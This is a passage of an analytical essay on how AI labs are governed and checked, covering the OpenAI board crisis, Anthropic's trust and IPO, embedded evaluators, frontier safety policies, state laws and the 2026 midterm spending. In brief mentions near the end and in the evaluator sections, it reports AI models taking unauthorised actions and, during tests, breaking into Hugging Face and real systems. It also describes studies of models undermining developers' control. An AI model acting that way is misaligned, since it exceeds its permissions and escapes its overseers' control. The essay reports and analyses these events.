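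By then protest had also become riskier for staff. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That year nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, without success. In 2026 staff supported Anthropic, but Google reportedly still made its own deal with the Pentagon. Protesters were now asking Google to leave a large market to competitors, whereas in 2018 they had asked it to give up one small contract when it had few serious rivals in AI.

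### The OpenAI board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders gave its board much stronger formal powers. They set OpenAI up as a non-profit in 2015. When OpenAI created a business to raise money in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control of the business, and investors accepted a cap on their profits. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity and promised to stop competing with another careful project, and help it instead, if that project came close to building human-level AI first.

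On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the other three were outsiders. They said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

Nobody disputed that OpenAI's board had the right to remove Sam Altman. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed him, also signed the letter. Altman returned after four days,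 and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Brookings rightly cites the revolt as proof of how much power AI researchers have, but they used that power to bring back a chief executive whom the directors no longer trusted. The bargaining-power argument for joining an AI company depends on staff pushing for caution, and staff who own shares may push against it.

The episode is less clear evidence of whether a board can stop a dangerous product. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The directors also explained themselves badly. Helen Toner, one of the four, gave fuller reasons only in 2024, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept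 more of the staff on their side. They would still have needed to persuade Microsoft, which had influence without a seat on the board.

### Computing power for safety, and who kept control

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, which would work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

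The promise was public and included a specific figure, but the team had no way to enforce it. Safety researchers needed the same chips as the people building products, and the leaders who settled such disputes also had to raise the next round of investment. This is a direct problem for anyone who joins a frontier company mainly for access to its computing power.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would own shares and run charitable programmes but give up control of the business. Campaigners objected, and twelve former employees, represented by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, asked a court to consider their arguments against the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block a conversion. In May 2025, after talking to them, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control.

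The company completed its restructuring that October. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

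These powers are strong on paper, and state officials can insist on them. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill says it's hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

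Altman or someone he designates still normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The committee has to step in to change that decision. OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how its boards work, so outsiders might never learn that the committee had threatened to stop a release, or had considered doing so and backed down.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

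Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before the crisis, designed a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trust owns a special class of share that lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission and the interests of the people it affects as well as those of its shareholders. This gives the directors some protection if investors sue over a costly safety decision, but it doesn't require them to make such decisions.

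The trust's known decisions so far have been about who sits on the board. The directors it has chosen include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. loops (2026) infers in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that it also picked Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust hadn't replaced him by late October. The trust had the right to choose most of the board, but during those months its directors held only three of the six seats filled. Shareholders had elected the other three directors, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Before the company listed its shares, the chief executive broke ties.

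Outsiders also cannot easily tell what the trustees can do. loops complains that neither the agreement governing the trust nor a separate voting agreement was public in early October. Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust could object through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. But Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing explicit requiring Anthropic to defer to its board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Both accounts could be right if the trust can stop a release only by finding directors willing to vote against it.

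Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus changed the balance of power again:

- **The founders** hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through one special share, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. That lets them elect the other three directors.
- **The trust** still elects four directors. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that when it appoints one particular director, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees.
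- **Other shareholders** have little say unless the founders fail to agree among themselves, in which case the founders' votes follow those of ordinary shareholders.

If the founders and the trust seriously disagreed, each could be sure of three directors, and the staff might choose the seventh. This gives employees a formal power that OpenAI's staff never had, similar to the board representative that Brookings suggested. They might not use this power to favour caution, because they also own shares in Anthropic, and holding back a valuable model could now reduce the share price the same day.

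The structure protects Anthropic well against a hostile investor, but less well against a mistake by the founders, who helped choose the first trustees. Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. The other members in late October were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement.

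Some of the pressure won't come through votes. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, which should make it less dependent on any one investor for a while. But Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found that several of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares. Google put in about $10 billion and offers another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion in shares. The Irish Times, in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market burning billions of dollars and asking investors for patience. A supplier's lack of votes is not very reassuring, because Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 and still helped to reverse the board's decision.

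No one has yet used the trust to overrule Anthropic's founders. To show that the trust can do this, the trustees would have to oppose the founders publicly over something expensive and win.

### What insiders have changed

Insiders have had more success shaping the details of products and working practices. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false text. Students at Brown University built a copy before the release was complete. OpenAI also spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026.

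Leaders who agreed with the safety staff chose these delays, so the delays are weak evidence of whether staff can hold back a model that leaders want to release. The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a less encouraging case. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety testers had about a week to test the model, and that staff were invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether it was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

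Employees have their best claim to have changed the rules in whistleblowing. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. After the agreements became a scandal that May, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares. In June, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public. In 2025, California passed a law that protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous way to do so.

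The staff probably made a difference here. Few outsiders knew about the agreements, so only people who had seen them could expose them. The staff's demand was also easy for companies to meet and hard to oppose in public.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 asked for much more. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace themselves and promised to let outside evaluators in. The timing is weak evidence that the letter helped, because several AI models had taken unauthorised actions that summer and both companies were facing questions from Congress. The promise to admit evaluators did at least produce something people can examine.

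### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had pledged to give evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of that information would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see it and report their conclusions.

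Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories the two agreed on beforehand. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

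METR had already begun a first assessment of Anthropic in August. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times.

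Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a serious safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same thing, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

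The access still let METR say something that Anthropic hadn't. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR used the private numbers to calculate 1.97 for one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That METR could publish this suggests Anthropic did not completely control its evaluators.

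Altman promised the same kind of access on 12 September. What OpenAI announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It signed agreements with four organisations for separate projects:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and expects to test the company's monitoring again.
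- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly what limited its work.
- Transluce will review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

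The published terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | Staff and time | What it may publish | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no announced end | Its findings, without a company veto | Sensitive material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, but nothing employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
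| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | One report, covering only models already released | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results, even though a company's most capable models may be unreleased. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's voluntary move and thinks it chose good evaluators, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

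One advantage of Transluce's agreement is that an outsider's evidence will reach people with the power to act on it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will get the full report without redactions, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

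Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic's arrangement with METR was never a real check because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

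METR's reports answer part of this criticism, since its staff disagreed with Anthropic in public despite those ties, but the reports don't answer the point about authority. Anthropic has said that by 15 December it will propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to keep them independent.

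## Effects on everyone else: rivals' safety practices, laws and the pace of development

METR's staff at Anthropic can check only the company that gave them access. Most of the danger lies outside that company, so a careful company reduces it mainly by making its rivals more careful or by helping governments do so. But it could also have little effect on its rivals, or push them to develop AI faster.

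### Where frontier safety policies came from

The idea of a frontier safety policy came from outside the companies. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under METR's old name, ARC Evals, proposes that a company list the dangerous abilities its current safeguards couldn't handle and test its models for early signs of them. If a model developed one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. The paper also proposes that outsiders be able to check whether the company is keeping its commitments.

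If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company shouldn't release it, even to its own staff, without safeguards that reliably stop users from getting this help. The company also shouldn't build anything stronger until its security is good enough to stop thieves from copying the model.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. METR had been advising several organisations and credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI more than two years earlier. So the idea came from people outside the companies, though at least one of them had learned about the problem while working at one. Anthropic was the first company willing to try it.

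OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined afterwards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below agreed limits.

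Anthropic (2026) counts the spread of these policies among its successes and says that its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It probably did, but METR was also promoting the idea, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Without Anthropic, another company would probably have gone first within a year. Anthropic gave the others a finished policy to copy and made it harder for them to say that no serious company could work this way.

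By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when releasing a model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Levels of dangerous capability that trigger action | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
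| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Companies most often copied the elements that were easier to adopt. Still, eight companies accepted, at least on paper, that they might have to stop some development. The count doesn't measure how strict each promise is, and companies can rewrite their promises.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This is partly a change of labels, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds any.

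OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a new clause under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival. Even so, one company's carelessness could lead OpenAI to loosen its own rules, which is the opposite of Amodei's race to the top.

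METR's original proposal allowed something similar, on stricter terms. A company could continue development if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including campaigning intensively for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to admit that, so the condition might have deterred them from using the exception casually.

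Anthropic's revision of February 2026, which dropped the promise to pause alone, followed the same reasoning about competitors. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The company now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds three commitments that depend on other companies:

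- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead** with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- **If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards,** Anthropic will match them and delay until it can.
- **If one competitor finds a better safeguard** that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

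The first commitment will rarely apply, because it requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, and the leading companies are usually within months of each other. The second applies only if all of them are careful, so one reckless company would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and may mean it, but outsiders have nothing definite to hold it to.

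By contrast, Google DeepMind's third framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced, covers more types of risk than its earlier ones. In April 2026 the company began tracking some risks before they become critical and raised its security standard, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

These policies faced their most demanding test in August 2026. On the 7th, OpenAI decided that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, which under its policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in one kind of training for its newest models, while its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

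A rival therefore made real sacrifices under a policy of the kind Anthropic had been the first to adopt. But OpenAI said it also slowed down because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Almost any company would have stopped to investigate that. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy because its models were reaching levels the company had only imagined when it wrote most of it in 2023.

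Anthropic's more ambitious hope was that models reaching these levels would persuade companies and governments to act together. It admits this mostly hasn't happened, because its tests were too ambiguous to support a strong public case. It also concedes that no company could implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, judged that protecting a model against the most capable governments' spies is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

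### Four attempts to make the rules binding

METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The following year, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed replacing them with a law. His bill, SB 1047, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued the companies over catastrophic harm.

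OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill more firmly. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

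Anthropic helped to weaken SB 1047 and then gave it lukewarm support. The weaker bill failed anyway, and a governor looking for reasons to veto it could point to doubts even at the company best known for caution. Defenders can say that a milder bill had a better chance of becoming law, and that Anthropic was right to fix provisions it thought would work badly.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It followed a report by experts Newsom had appointed, and it required much less than the earlier bill. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They can still change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and explain why. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

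| Measure | Anthropic | Other companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Endorsed it | Industry groups opposed it, and OpenAI preferred federal or European rules | Law since 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A co-founder called an early version too broad | Investors and industry groups opposed it | Signed in December 2025 after the governor weakened it |
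| EU code of practice | Signed it | OpenAI and Google signed, Meta refused | In use since 2025 as one way to comply with EU law |

SB 53 comes close to the best kind of evidence for a safety-minded developer's influence, because Anthropic supported it when much of the industry resisted, and campaigners had already failed to get a similar bill enacted. But SB 53 was milder, and the governor's own experts had recommended much of its approach. Campaign groups such as Encode had sponsored it from the beginning, while Anthropic endorsed it near the end. Anthropic probably deserves no more than a modest share of the credit for getting the bill signed.

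Anthropic's earlier influence on the contents of these laws was probably greater. SB 53 requires companies to describe the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the EU code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Both ideas were already in the companies' policies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic's recent changes but credits the company with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks that legislators could then turn into law.

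These laws apply to companies that might not have copied Anthropic voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. But the laws mostly require what the leading companies were already doing, and California's doesn't require any developer to pause. When legislators base a law on developers' own practices, they can write something workable quickly, but they may also settle for what developers find comfortable.

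The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

The companies' disagreement over regulation spread to election campaigns in 2026. Leading the Future, a network of groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm.

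Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei himself gave $1 million without that limit. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First also had other large sources of funds. At the end of June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's $80 million total. Anthropic had given $20 million by then.

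The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat didn't keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat.

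In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who will represent San Francisco in Congress, but most of its Republicans lost. A third camp, made up of two groups funded by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, attacked ten candidates, and all ten lost. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the other two camps combined.

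Gage warns against reading much into these results. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, most of the ten targets were Republicans, and many of the winners would probably have won anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, likewise thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

The results do make legislators less afraid of the industry's money. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models, which would go well beyond SB 53, though President Trump would have to sign it. If it passes, Anthropic could fairly say it had asked for tougher rules and paid to promote them, but a Democratic landslide and public anger would explain more of the change.

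People who have never built AI may also have done more to slow it down than companies' safety policies have. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, often after campaigns by residents. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, and technology shares fell after the election. Many of these voters care about electricity bills or noise rather than catastrophe, and companies can build elsewhere. But a shortage of data centres would restrict every developer, careful or not, which no company's safety policy has done.

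### Founders worried about one another

Three of the leading AI developers began partly as safety projects. When DeepMind was founded in 2010, no rival was ahead of it, and few researchers would discuss human-level AI. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, already thought human-level AI might be the greatest danger of the century. DeepMind's success and its sale to Google then gave other people reason to worry.

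OpenAI grew out of a worry that Google would develop AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that probably nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. About five years later, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to put safety first. The pattern continued when Musk started xAI in 2023, after turning against OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

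Each founder could reasonably say that someone else already had the technology. But each new company hired more researchers and attracted more investment, which gave its rivals a reason to move faster and gave other worried founders a reason to start their own companies.

The release of ChatGPT is the best evidence that one of these companies sped up the others. Google had developed a conversational model called LaMDA by 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red", and within five months Google released its own chatbot and announced the merger of its two main AI research groups. Since Google already had the technology, OpenAI's main effect was to make Google release a chatbot despite its concerns.

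Anthropic waited until others had released chatbots, so its early effect on this race was smaller. Later it drew money into the race and set the pace more directly. Amazon had no leading model when it agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in the company. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat OpenAI's best model on many tests. This dismayed some supporters who had understood that the company would avoid pushing the frontier forward. A year later Anthropic released Claude Code, an AI programmer that works from a command line, and OpenAI and Google each released a similar tool within about four months.

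The competition has since begun to reinforce itself. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributes much of the increase to AI speeding up the company's own research. A company that gets ahead can now use its best model to build the next one, so falling behind is a bigger disadvantage and holding back is harder.

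### What money and chips would have done anyway

Much of the technology came from elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Toronto started the boom in neural networks in 2012, using chips designed for video games. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. That same year, a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported that models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data, more than two years before OpenAI's better-known work on the subject. Chips kept providing more computing power per dollar, and large technology companies had plenty of money to buy them.

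Other developers also matched GPT-3 fairly quickly. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models of similar size about a year later. This suggests that developers could build such a model without OpenAI's secrets. But both companies had seen GPT-3 work, and an expensive experiment is much easier to justify after someone else has shown that it succeeds. If OpenAI had never existed, Google might have built a similar model at nearly the same time but not released it for years.

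Computing power and published research probably made models like GPT-3 likely within a few years, whatever these founders did. Their companies changed how soon the public got such models and how quickly investors paid for the next ones. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI brought the commercial race forward by a year or two and that Anthropic added less, perhaps months. In the break-even calculation, the harm from even a few months of acceleration can cancel out the benefit of a good chance of influence.

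These estimates may be too harsh, because a race that began later might also have moved faster, and the earlier start gave the public and governments more time to get used to weaker models. Still, the founders were wrong if they expected another careful company to reduce the pressure on its rivals.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the value of a few months

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use its lead in AI capabilities for defence. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at attacking computer systems, so Anthropic withheld it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access, hoping they would find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model.

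| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected defenders |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that Astra may have reached its "Critical" level for hacking |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute reports that two Astra models beat its hardest test network |

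Only the defenders had access to this class of model for about two months. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, perhaps because he counts from a different point. The restriction only partly ended in June, because Fable 5 passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic still offers a public version with strong safeguards and a separate Mythos version that organisations must apply to use.

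OpenAI took about four months to reach a capability it found similarly worrying, and by December its models had gone further. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to defeat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much better protected network in every completed run, at a typical cost of $168 for the newer model. Their task was easier because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave them extra access. OpenAI can also restrict what its customers do with Astra, so rivals catching up didn't immediately give criminals these abilities.

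Open-weight models are a harder limit on what a company can achieve by restricting its own model. If they stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November. It might take longer, since Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the usual trend at exploiting flaws. Restricting one company's model could therefore delay a patient attacker by about half a year, or perhaps a year.

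Half a year helps only if defenders can act in that time. A software company can fix a known flaw in days, but the fix doesn't protect users until they install it, which may take hospitals and factories months. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who haven't installed it at greater risk. The number of flaws that Glasswing's members found therefore overstates the benefit. A better measure would be how many they fixed on machines in use before attackers could have found them.

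Epoch AI's review found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers must also exploit them. If the review is right, Anthropic probably did more good by keeping the model away from attackers than by giving it to defenders.

The restriction also covered only customers. In the months after Glasswing began, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's tests, and Anthropic discovered that its own models had entered real systems during its tests. None of this required an outside attacker to obtain the models. OpenAI responded by cutting its riskier work off from the internet and requiring stronger barriers around code that its models write.
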